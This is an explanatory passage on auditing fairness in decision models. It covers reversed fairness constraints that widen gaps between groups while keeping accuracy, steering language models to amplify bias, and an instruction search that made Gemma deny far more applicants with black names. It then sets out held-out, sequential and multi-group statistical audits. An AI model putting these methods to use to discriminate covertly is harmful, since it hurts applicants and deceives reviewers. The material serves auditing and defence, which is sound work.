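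An auditor with access to the network's internals and to people's group labels could test for this by comparing the network with one of the same design, trained on the same data with no constraint. If a probe recovers the group much more accurately from the firm's network, the firm's training has probably rewarded that information. The probe cannot show whether the training favoured or disfavoured the protected group, because a fairness penalty produces the same rise in accuracy. To find out, the auditor can build a two-headed copy of the network, as Lohaus and colleagues did, and check whether the group score pushes decisions for or against the protected group.

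A low probe score would not clear the firm, because the 2022 experiments examined only the last layer and a small shift in the gap could be indistinguishable from the random variation between training runs. The method is also of little use for a simple model such as logistic regression, which has no internal layers to probe, but the auditor can read the weight on each input of such a model directly.

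### How much does the tool add for someone who wants to discriminate?

Without using an optimiser, an employer can reject older applicants by writing an age limit into the hiring software, and a lender can refuse applicants from a list of postcodes. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC that employers could mask their prejudice by using data mining to find non-obvious proxies. They considered this fear technically sound but not a priority. They argued that most employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such "complex and costly mechanisms". They expected unintentional discrimination to be far more common.

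The point about cost is weaker now. Free libraries and commercial software do the difficult part, and the search needs little computing time. In a worked example in SAS's *Fair AI Tools Action Set* documentation, ten rounds of training cut the largest gap between groups from about 37% to about 1%, while the misclassification rate rose by about 2%. The example narrows the gap rather than widening it, but it suggests how far a constraint can move a gap with little loss of accuracy. The point about proof has held up better. An employer who is unlikely to be caught using a crude method gains little from a subtle one.

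A reversed constraint makes the most difference when someone is already checking accuracy. In the lending example, refusing everyone with a prepaid phone raises the error rate from 21% to 36%, which any competent review would notice. The selective rule raises it by less than one point. A person would struggle to find the combination of inputs that does this by hand, particularly among hundreds of weak proxies, but a reversed constraint finds it automatically and stays within a chosen loss tolerance. The disparity is still visible in the selection rates, because the selective rule leaves a gap of 14 points and the protected group's rate is 76% of the other group's, below the four-fifths threshold.

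So the tools probably add little for someone whose decisions nobody examines, and more for someone whose reviewer checks only inputs and accuracy. They add much less if the reviewer also measures the gap between groups.

It is late to withhold the code, because the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction* page, a guide to the method of Agarwal and colleagues, links to two public implementations and a tutorial. Restricting it would also hinder honest developers, who need the same code to narrow gaps, and auditors, who need it to find the range of gaps available at a given accuracy. Withholding group data from developers has a similar drawback, since Agarwal and colleagues described achieving fairness without that data during training as an open problem.

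*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) analysed 300 statements that researchers submitted to NeurIPS in 2020. Some researchers argued that improving an existing capability was unlikely to help people misuse it, since anyone already could. Others worried that an easier tool lowers the barrier to misuse. The first argument is too convenient to accept in every case, since nearly every paper improves on something. But it is fairly strong here, because reversing a fairness constraint takes little more than changing a sign in public code.

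### Why "the model does not use race" is no answer to a gap

A firm that says its model was not given group membership is describing the model's inputs, but a gap between groups is measured in its decisions. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tested how much restricting the inputs limits the gap. They simulated loan defaults using real mortgage applications from Boston, and assumed that race had no direct effect on default. They trained a model on 2,000 borrowers with about 50 variables each, then compared its risk predictions by race for 2,000 new borrowers.

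Removing race from the inputs left much of the difference between white, black and Hispanic borrowers in place. When Gillis and Spiess also removed the ten variables most correlated with race, the difference shrank but persisted, because the remaining variables could together reconstruct much of the removed information. The defaults were simulated, so the size of the difference is not evidence about actual lenders. But the simulation shows that a gap can survive the removal of race and its closest correlates even when nobody is trying to preserve it. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) similarly argue in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that if developers remove the most intuitive proxies for a predictive trait, AI systems find less intuitive ones.

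Removing race can even make matters worse. Gillis and Spiess give the example of a credit score that measures minority borrowers' creditworthiness less accurately because it undervalues the kinds of credit they tend to use. A model can give the score less weight for these borrowers only if group membership is one of its inputs.

They favour testing a lender's pricing rule on a controlled set of borrowers before the lender uses it. The auditor doesn't need to know how the model produces a gap, because the count of approvals in each group is the same whether the model used the group, the phone or some combination of inputs that nobody can name. The auditor can establish the gap and then ask the firm to explain it.

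The auditor needs group labels for the test cases, even though the model does not. A firm that trained its model with a fairness constraint, whether to narrow or widen group disparities, must have had group labels or an estimate of them at the time, though it may tell the auditor that it holds no such data. Asking whether anyone used group membership at any stage of training or model selection is therefore more useful than asking whether it is an input.

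## Can bias controls in language models be turned the other way?

A firm that uses a language model to assess applicants often has no part in training it, so it has no fairness constraint to set or reverse. The firm can still adjust the model while it runs, for example by steering, which pushes the model's internal calculations towards or away from a bias. A single number sets the direction and strength of the push, so changing its sign can turn a control that reduces bias into one that increases it. The size of the increase varies greatly between models.

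### How steering works

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations. To find a direction for bias, researchers run the model on many pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a stereotyped and a neutral answer to the same question. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a steering vector, v. While the model runs, a program adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

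new h = h + c × v

The coefficient c sets the strength of the program's adjustment, and its sign sets the direction. The model's trained weights stay the same.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, refined this for gender by scaling the push to each input:

new h = h + λ × (the part of h that lies along v)

If an input leans 3 units towards "female", setting λ to −1 removes the lean. Setting it to −2 makes the input lean 3 units towards "male", and setting it to +1 doubles the lean towards "female" to 6 units.

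Researchers asked eight models which gender a sentence described, and scored the typical difference between the probabilities of a female and a male answer. With the steering coefficient λ set to −1, the score fell in every model, from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo-2-7B. Many of the sentences stated the gender outright, so part of the fall came from models no longer reporting a gender given in the text. In a separate task, where Qwen-1.8B filled in missing pronouns, a coefficient of −2 roughly reversed the model's original leanings, after a correction for the new kind of sentence. These tests show that steering can remove or flip a gender bias, but they used negative coefficients, so they don't measure how far it can amplify one.

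One cannot tell from a coefficient's sign whether it reduces or increases bias without knowing which way the vector points. In *Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025), the vector pointed towards the less stereotyped answer, so a positive coefficient, typically about 1.6, reduced bias. An auditor who finds a coefficient in a firm's settings therefore has to test what it does.

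Siddique and colleagues tested steering on Mistral 7B using BBQ, a standard set of questions. In one question, a 62-year-old and a 29-year-old had a meeting, and the model must identify who forgot about it. The text doesn't include that information, so the right answer is "cannot be determined". Across eight kinds of bias, steering raised accuracy by an average of 12.8 percentage points. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, from 50.7% to 46.8%. They warn that someone could steer a model to be more biased, but they don't measure this.

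### What happens when the push goes the other way

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both adding and subtracting the same directions. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, and similar errors in which an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C, draws the model away from a correct answer. Across five models, subtracting the direction lowered the rate of such errors by up to 42 percentage points, while adding it raised the rate by up to 7. At strengths that left at least 90% of correct answers intact, subtracting it corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors.

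The figures show that a control that removes a lot of bias may add much less when reversed. We can't infer from them how much steering would widen a gap between groups, because these biases have nothing to do with protected groups and the models answered with single letters.

The most direct measurements for social bias come from *Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), which studied diffusion language models. These models write by filling in blanks over many passes instead of producing one word after another. On BBQ questions with no determinable answer, the study measured how often the model named a targeted group, minus how often it named the other group in the question. It compared steering at a fixed strength with steering whose strength varied while the model produced its answer.

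| Model | Targeted group | Gap without steering | Best fixed-strength method | Varying strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Black people | 1.8 points | 4.6 | 16.7 |
| LLaDA-8B | Arab people | −0.2 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| LLaDA-8B | Old people | −5.5 | 25.8 | 31.8 |
| Dream-7B | Black people | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| LLaDA-MoE | Black people | 3.0 | 25.6 | 23.3 |

Steering widened the gap in all three models, but by very different amounts. For three other groups (Asian, Latino and white people), varying the steering strength spoiled so many of LLaDA-8B's answers that Hashmi and colleagues counted the attempts as failures. The gap measures only how often the model names a group, whether or not the answer is unflattering.

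With the sign reversed, the same method reduced LLaDA-8B's gap for black people from 1.8 points to 0.2. Because the original gap was small, this is weak evidence that the method could correct a serious bias.

On a second set of questions, about social stigma, steering raised LLaDA-8B's share of stigmatising answers from 17.6% to 58.1%. Steering also changed answers to questions without the racial descriptions being tested, so it may have pushed the model towards particular answers more than towards bias about any group.

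Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a similar effect in a task closer to a real decision. They applied a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, to two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. One feature responded to mentions of black patients, but also to words about cocaine and prison. The researchers asked the models whether patients in 500 hospital summaries were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

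Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so these figures are probably closer to the maximum effect than to a typical one. Race never appeared as a reason in the models' explanations, so such explanations are poor evidence that race played no part.

Steering a model too strongly damages its answers. In the experiments by Siddique and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ fell again once the coefficient passed 1.6. In LLaDA-8B, the steering that produced the 16.7-point gap also made 7.8% of answers unusable, compared with none before steering. This damage limits how far someone can widen a gap unnoticed, much as the loss tolerance does in a reversed constraint.

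### Adding a bias in order to remove it

Researchers sometimes amplify a bias because a stronger signal is easier to trace. Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, taught five models an invented word for a country whose people fit a stereotype, such as always being late. They trained only the numbers that represent the new word. They then compared how each model processed the invented word and a real country's name to identify the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contributed most to the stereotyped answer. They switched those heads off and told the model to avoid stereotypes.

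Another language model rated the stereotyping in the answers from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). When people compared pairs of answers, they agreed with its ranking 88% of the time.

| Model | Original | With the bias added | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.49 | 1.96 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.34 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.15 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.12 | 1.60 | 0.54 |

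The removal tests used the names of real countries, so the benefit went beyond the invented word. But adding the bias first made a large difference only in Llama-3.2-3B, where the same removal method without that step reached 0.71. In the other four models, the scores with and without that step were within 0.07 of each other. To reduce the risk of harm, Islam and colleagues did not release the biased models.

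### Reducing one bias can worsen another

A developer trying to reduce one bias can also increase another by accident. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, each time targeting bias about race, religion, gender or profession. They measured all four kinds of bias after each of the 160 experiments, which gave 640 evaluations. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases.

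The score comes from StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. It combines two things:

score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

Coherence is the percentage of cases in which the model ranks a relevant continuation above the irrelevant one. S is the percentage in which it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. A model with a coherence of 100 and an S of 60 scores 80. Its score falls to 72 if either S rises to 64 or coherence drops to 90. The 31.5% therefore includes models that became less coherent without becoming more biased. The results for religion are also unstable because they rest on only 78 test items.

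Even so, a separate count of only stereotyped preferences showed many cases in which one bias fell and another rose. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn overlapping ideas of race, religion, gender and work, so changing one disturbs the others. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a set of tests for the side effects of steering, found a trade-off even within one category, since reducing implicit bias in Qwen-2.5-7B could worsen explicit bias.

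A test of a bias control therefore has to cover groups that the developer did not target. A developer who reports results only for the targeted group may miss the harm.

### What test prompts can detect

An auditor can ask a model the same questions before and after a change and compare the answers. Hashmi and colleagues point out that fewer "can't tell" answers and more unusable ones are warning signs the auditor can spot without knowing which group someone has targeted. When they steered LLaDA-8B against black people, "can't tell" answers fell from 76.3% to 48.1%.

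But these signs can be missing. In Dream-7B, the share of "can't tell" answers barely changed, from 58.7% to 58.3%, and every answer stayed usable, yet the gap grew from 3.3 to 7.5 points. An auditor would have had to compare the groups directly to find the increase.

The order of the answers also affects the measured bias. LLaDA-8B's gap under steering was 39.5 points when the targeted group was option A, but averaged 5.3 points when it was B or C. A test that always used one order could badly overstate or understate the bias, so the auditor should rotate the options. The auditor must also question the system that customers use, because steering does not change the stored weights.

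Some researchers argue that testing a model's answers is not enough. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity. They gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 invented mortgage applications, each once with a typically white name and once with a typically black one. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names, a difference of two applications. The researchers then took 32 approved applications with white names and steered the model towards its internal pattern for black names. At the highest steering strength, almost all the approvals became denials.

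Steering mainly turned approvals into denials and rarely did the reverse. In Qwen2.5-14B the effect was strongest for applications with black names, and in Llama-3.1-8B steering produced no reliable reversals. The steering was up to 40 times as large as the average internal difference between the two sets of names. The experiment shows that someone with access to Gemma's internals could make it discriminate, but not that ordinary applicants were treated unequally.

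An auditor can use steering in the same way to look for hidden dependence on a trait. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed explicit mentions of the trait from test cases, varied it inside the model and measured how much the predictions changed. In simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis, the predictions often depended substantially on protected traits, even where ordinary tests of inputs and outputs had found little bias. An auditor can use such a test to find dependence that a later change to the model could bring out.

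### From questionnaires to decisions about people

A good score on a bias questionnaire is weak evidence of how a model will treat real applicants. StereoSet counts "It's so cold there" as the stereotyped continuation of a sentence about a friend from Norway, but that stereotype is unlikely to harm a Norwegian loan applicant. In BBQ's ambiguous questions the model can avoid bias by answering "can't tell", but a lender eventually has to approve or refuse. The questionnaires also contain no data on real applicants or who repaid, so an auditor can't use them to calculate a lender's selection rates or its equal opportunity gap.

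Ahsan and Wallace tried to reduce bias in the smaller Gemma model. When they asked it to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were black. Switching off the model's race feature cut this to 46%, a bigger improvement than they got by telling the model to avoid stereotypes. The same approach worked less well when the model had to assess risks from realistic clinical notes.

Testing a model on paired applications, identical except for the name, comes closer to a real decision if the auditor includes the firm's instructions. Tripathy and Buckmann had another model search for instructions that would lower Gemma's approvals for black names without telling it to treat races differently. They ran the search four times. With the most effective instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% of identical ones with black names, in a test on 500 pairs not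 used in the search. In the least effective run, the rates were 19.6% and 17.8%. An auditor who tested the same model without the firm's instructions would have missed both gaps.

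## How does a held-out test detect a widened gap?

Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma on applications they had not used in their search for instructions. An auditor who suspects a widened gap likewise needs cases that the modeller did not use to build the model.

### Why the training cases are not enough

A training program picks the model that scores best on its training cases, and part of that score is luck. Suppose a program compares 20 candidate models on 200 people from each of two groups, and every candidate has a true demographic parity gap of 0.10. With that many people, the measured gap typically differs from the true one by about 0.05. If these errors were independent, the narrowest of the 20 measured gaps would be about 0.01 on average and the widest about 0.19. A fairness constraint would favour the model with the measured gap of 0.01, but new applicants would face a gap of 0.10.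 Real candidates share the same training cases, so their errors are correlated and the effect of comparing 20 is smaller, but a real search also compares far more than 20 models, which increases the effect.

A reversed constraint should produce the opposite error, because it favours the model whose gap looks widest on the training cases. The gap among new people will usually be somewhat narrower than the gap in the training data.

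In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with three kinds of fairness penalty, using neural networks trained on the COMPAS data. With every method, the gap between men and women was wider on new cases than on the training cases, especially when there were few training cases. Some penalties slightly reduced the difference between the training gap and the gap on new cases, while others increased it, in some cases doubling it.

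Their bound on the discrepancy is tightest when the two groups are the same size, so they tried drawing half of each training batch from each group. With 2,500 training cases, this cut one method's gap on new cases from 0.098 to 0.008, but with 250 it cut the gap only from 0.101 to 0.059. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026), using a different approach, similarly concludes that a training gap is reliable only if the model has not adapted too closely to its training cases and neither group is extremely small.

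### The test, step by step

1. The auditor chooses the measure, the limit on the gap and the number of people to test, before seeing any results.
2. The auditor draws held-out cases, ideally at random from the people the system judges.
3. The auditor runs the finished model on these cases and records each decision alongside the person's group.
4. The auditor computes the gap and its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result.
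5. The auditor adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors to get a 95% confidence interval, and compares the whole interval with the limit.

For a demographic parity gap, the standard error is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people tested. If an auditor repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

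Model C, the invented model that a reversed constraint selected earlier, has selection rates of 0.53 and 0.36. If the auditor tests 200 people from each group and the model approves 106 and 72 of them, the gap is 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.049 and an interval from 0.07 to 0.27. The table shows the results for other sample sizes, with the same measured rates and a limit of 0.05.

| People tested per group | Margin of error | 95% interval | Conclusion |
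|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.19 | −0.02 to 0.36 | Cannot rule out a gap of zero |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 0.03 to 0.31 | There is a gap, but it may be within the limit |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 0.07 to 0.27 | The gap exceeds the limit |
| 800 | ±0.05 | 0.12 to 0.22 | The gap exceeds the limit |

Showing that a fair model meets the limit takes more people than showing that an unfair one exceeds it when the fair model's gap is close to the limit. Model B has rates of 0.47 and 0.45, a gap of 0.02. With 200 people per group, its interval runs from −0.08 to 0.12, so the auditor can't tell whether it meets the limit of 0.05. To bring the upper end below 0.05, the auditor would need about 2,120 people per group, even if the test reproduced the true rates exactly.

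The equal opportunity gap needs even larger samples, because it counts only people who merited the favourable decision. If the bank's 1,400 borrowers from the first example were held-out cases, its demographic parity gap of 18 points would have a margin of error of about 6 points. Its equal opportunity gap would have a similar margin, but that gap is only 10 points and is based on 800 borrowers, 200 of them in group B. Measuring it also requires outcomes, which take time to arrive, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An auditor can measure the demographic parity gap as soon as the model has made its decisions, by comparing selection rates.

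### How many people are enough?

An auditor should work out the sample size beforehand from the smallest gap worth detecting. A common target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero if the gap is real. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / gap²

For rates of 0.50 and 0.40, this gives about 385 people per group. For 0.50 and 0.45, it gives about 1,560, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample needed. Model C's gap is wide enough that 130 people per group would be sufficient. With only 50 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about three times in five.

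The number of people tested from the smaller group limits which gaps a test can detect. In the comparison of 0.50 with 0.40, testing more people from the larger group helps a little, but the auditor still needs at least 190 from the smaller one. If that group makes up a twentieth of applicants, a random sample would have to include about 4,000 people. Sampling the smaller group more heavily reduces the total, provided the auditor can identify its members before testing them.

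In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the smallest group in which any result could count as evidence. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals to show a significant disadvantage. If it refuses half, the same group needs at least 9 refusals. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of 35 the model must refuse everyone, which would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time.

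The standard formula also becomes unreliable when the counts are small. Ferrara and colleagues use it only when at least 30 people in the group and at least 30 outside it received each decision. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates this with the observed decisions, and draws many plausible values of the gap. The auditor reports a disparity if zero lies outside the middle 95% of these values. This gives a more trustworthy interval for a small group, though still a wide one.

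A result of no significant gap can mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the printed result looks the same in each case (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026, *KAISEN*). An auditor can avoid some of this confusion by reporting an interval for the gap and the smallest gap the test could reliably have found.

### A safety test inside the training program

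A developer can build a held-out test into training, so that the training program does not return a model that fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced a framework for this in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They called such programs "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels.

Their basic program for predicting a number, such as a grade, splits the data in two. It uses 20% to select a candidate, the most accurate model it can find that is predicted to pass the safety test. It then runs the test on the other 80%, which it did not use to choose the candidate, and computes an upper bound on the unfairness from these cases. The program returns the model if the bound is within the user's limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

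The program can compute the bound in two ways. Hoeffding's inequality gives

average + b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

where m is the number of measurements, b is the range of values each one can take, and δ is the chance of error that the user will accept. It works for any independent measurements within a known range. Student's t-test uses the variation actually seen in the data, which usually gives a tighter bound, but it assumes that the average follows a bell curve. For model C, with 200 pairs of people and a 95% interval, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.19 and the t-test one of about 0.10. Matching the t-test would take about four times as many people.

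The difference can be much larger. In an invented hiring example, the program using Hoeffding's inequality needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to return a model more than half the time. With the t-test, it needed about 10,000.

Thomas and colleagues then used real data on 43,303 students in Brazil to predict each student's average grade over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They defined unfairness as the difference between men and women in average prediction error. This definition allows a model to predict higher grades for one group if that group earns them, but not to overestimate one group and underestimate the other. They limited the difference to 0.05, with a 5% chance of error. They tested each student's prediction with a model trained on all the other students.

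| Method | Difference in average error between men and women (grade points) |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.28 |
| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest | 0.27 |
| Linear regression with a weak fairness penalty | 0.26 |
| Linear regression with a strong fairness penalty | 0.04 |
| Three versions with a safety test | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The three ordinary methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's without being designed to. The versions with a safety test always returned a model and stayed within the limit, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. The strong penalty also brought the average difference below 0.05, but the spread of its results suggested that it would break the limit more than 5% of the time. The experiment is a weak check of the 5% guarantee, because any two of the 43,303 training sets differed by only two students.

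In a second, more direct test of the guarantee, Thomas and colleagues repeated training 250 times to predict whether a student's average would be above 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. Only the programs with a safety test reliably stayed within all five limits. Fairlearn and the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues each broke at least one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods, because neither was built for all five definitions. For three of them, the researchers had Fairlearn enforce equalized odds instead.

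### What newer methods add

In the 2019 programs, the safety test covers one finished model. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the test to every model that someone might later build from the same data. In the paper's setting, a data producer converts people's records into lists of numbers called representations, and customers train their own models on these representations. The producer wants to guarantee that no customer's model will have a demographic parity gap above a chosen limit.

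To test this, the producer trains an adversary, a model whose only aim is to make the gap as wide as possible. This is a reversed constraint with no limit on error, used here as a safety check. Luo and colleagues prove that for two groups the gap equals

|covariance of decision and group| / variance of group

so the adversary can widen the gap by getting as good as possible at guessing each person's group. The program then runs the adversary on held-out cases and computes an upper bound on its gap. If even the adversary's gap is within the limit, a customer who uses only these representations should not be able to exceed it, whatever their motives.

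They ran their method 20 times for each setting on three data sets, allowing a 10% chance of failure. It stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the six competing methods failed too often on at least one data set, including several that had met the limit on the validation data used to tune them. A safety test therefore needs cases that nobody has used for tuning.

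The guarantee assumes that new people resemble those in the data and that the adversary is the best possible. In practice, the adversary is only the best that training could find. The program stops after one failed test because, if it kept trying new candidates on the same held-out cases, an unfair one would eventually pass by chance.

### Someone has to choose the measure

The safety test checks whatever condition its user writes. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, which explains the 2019 work for a general audience, describes an interface where the user types a formula such as

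|FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1

FN is the false negative rate, the share of people who deserved the favourable decision but did not get it. This formula therefore limits the equal opportunity gap to 10 points. The program cannot check whether the formula is a sensible definition of fairness. A user could set a limit so loose that almost any model passes, or choose a measure on which the model happens to do well. A user could even require a wide gap, and the program would confirm with 95% confidence that the model had one.

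Whether a held-out test detects a gap can depend on which measure it uses. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) trained a neural network to predict high incomes from census records, using the method of Agarwal and colleagues to limit the demographic parity gap between men and women. On new cases, that gap was 0.004, but the equal opportunity gap was 0.32, meaning that the share of high earners the model correctly identified differed by 32 percentage points between the sexes. A certificate for demographic parity would have been accurate but omitted this larger disparity.

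A claim that a model passed a safety test therefore means little unless it includes the formula, the limit and the permitted chance of error. Someone other than the modeller, such as a regulator or an independent auditor, should set all three.

### Testing while decisions arrive

With a fixed-size test, the auditor must wait for the full sample even if a gap is obvious early on. Checking the results along the way raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches, using all the data so far, a fair model will fail at least once about 19% of the time.

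Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round, the auditor sees one decision from each group, counted as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Before seeing them, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½, where a positive λ is a bet that the model favours group 0. The money then changes as follows:

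new total = old total × ( 1 + λ × (decision in group 0 − decision in group 1) )

If the groups have equal selection rates, no way of choosing λ increases the total on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then caps the chance of the total ever reaching 20 at 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every round and report a gap as soon as the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole audit.

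With model C, a gambler who always staked a third of the money on the favoured group would reach 20 after roughly 100 pairs on average. A real auditor would probably need more pairs, because they would have to estimate a good stake from earlier rounds. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, much as in a fixed-size test.

To test against a limit other than zero, the auditor subtracts the limit from each difference, runs a separate bet for each direction and waits for either total to reach 40. The method can correct for a sample that over-represents some people and can keep running after the model changes. In an experiment on census data, Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test detected the change and kept false alarms within the set rate. Repeated fixed-size tests with no correction raised far too many false alarms.

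Pitsiorlas and colleagues used a related method that can also stop early if it finds that a model is within its limit. They drew people one at a time from a held-out pool, up to 4,000 per audit, and ran each audit 20 times. The limit was 0.05, and all four gaps below exceeded it.

| Measure | Gap in the whole pool | Average number of people tested | Audits that found the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
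| Demographic parity | 0.172 | 191 | 20 of 20 |
| Demographic parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 15 of 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.082 | 2,492 | 6 of 20 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 4 of 20 |

The remaining audits were inconclusive, and none wrongly cleared a model. So an early-stopping audit can find a wide gap with little testing, but when the gap is near the limit, it often can't tell whether the gap exceeds it. A modeller who kept the gap just above the limit would be much harder to catch than one who widened it as far as possible, but would also do less harm.

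### Testing many groups at once

Kearns and colleagues showed that an auditor who compares only men with women, or only black with white applicants, can miss a subgroup that the model treats badly. But testing every combination of traits makes false alarms more likely. With 50 independent comparisons at the 5% level, a fair model has a 92% chance of failing at least one.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a way to test many overlapping groups while controlling the errors. The method needs only the model's predictions and the true outcomes on held-out cases. It resamples those cases thousands of times and records how far the measured disparities in each resample are from their original values. To set limits that hold for all groups at once, the auditor uses the largest of these deviations in each resample.

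Wrongly certifying that the model treats a group acceptably could leave people unprotected, so the audit limits the chance that even one certificate is false. Flagging a group only prompts a closer look, so the audit allows a set share of flags, such as 10%, to be false on average.

They tried this on 6,781 defendants from the COMPAS data, grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. They flagged groups in which the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk was at least 5 percentage points above average. Among black defendants, they flagged the younger groups. They also flagged nearly every other group under 25, so a comparison by race alone would have missed part of the pattern.

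Another measure gave a different result on the same data. Among defendants rated high risk, Cherian and Candès could certify with 90% confidence that black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white ones. By that measure, a high-risk rating was no less accurate for black defendants than for white ones, which is what the developers of COMPAS had argued.

Covering many groups takes a lot of data. In a simulation, the method certified about 15% of the groups it should have certified when it had 100 held-out cases, and 71% when it had 1,600. An auditor with a small sample may do better by choosing a few important groups in advance.

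### When the test data share the fault

Setting cases aside protects against overfitting, but not against errors in the data. If a firm collects one pool of records and splits it at random, any errors in the pool will affect about the same share of test cases as training cases. The model can then pass a test that contains the same errors it learned from.

In the bank example, errors in the test data can hide most of the gap. In group B, 200 borrowers repaid and the model approved 160 of them, or 80%, compared with 90% in group A. Suppose the records wrongly list 20 of the 40 it refused as defaulters. The model now appears to approve 160 of 180, or 89%, and the measured equal opportunity gap shrinks from 10 points to about 1. Testing more people from the same pool would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The demographic parity gap would still be 18 points, because it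 doesn't depend on who repaid, but it would also be wrong if the pool left out some of the applicants.

The fault can be accidental. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others, which found that a widely used health-risk tool gave black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. The tool used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the health system had spent less on black patients. A held-out test that also used costs as the outcome could have missed the problem.

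Chugg and colleagues warn that a poorly designed audit may certify a system as fair while hiding problems with where the data came from. An auditor can reduce this risk by drawing cases directly from the people the system assesses and by checking a sample of recorded outcomes against original documents, such as payment records. Comparing several measures also helps, because an error in the recorded outcomes will affect some measures and not others.

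### What a gap says about intent

A held-out test can show that a disparity exists and estimate its size, but it can't show what caused it. In the student-grade experiment, three ordinary methods produced a consistent bias against women, although their users had not asked for it. A reversed constraint could have produced the same numbers. Whether a gap harms people doesn't depend on the modeller's motives, so an auditor can ask for a correction without establishing them.

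The auditor can check whether accuracy required the gap by comparing the model with others in the set of good models. If the lender uses model C, the auditor can show that model B is equally accurate and has a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.17. The comparison works best when the auditor runs both models on the same held-out people, because the models will agree on most decisions and much of the random variation will cancel out. With 200 people per group, the range for the difference between the two gaps would be 0.01 to 0.29 if each model were tested on a separate sample. It would narrow to between 0.10 and 0.20 if both models judged the same people and disagreed about as few of them as their selection rates allow.

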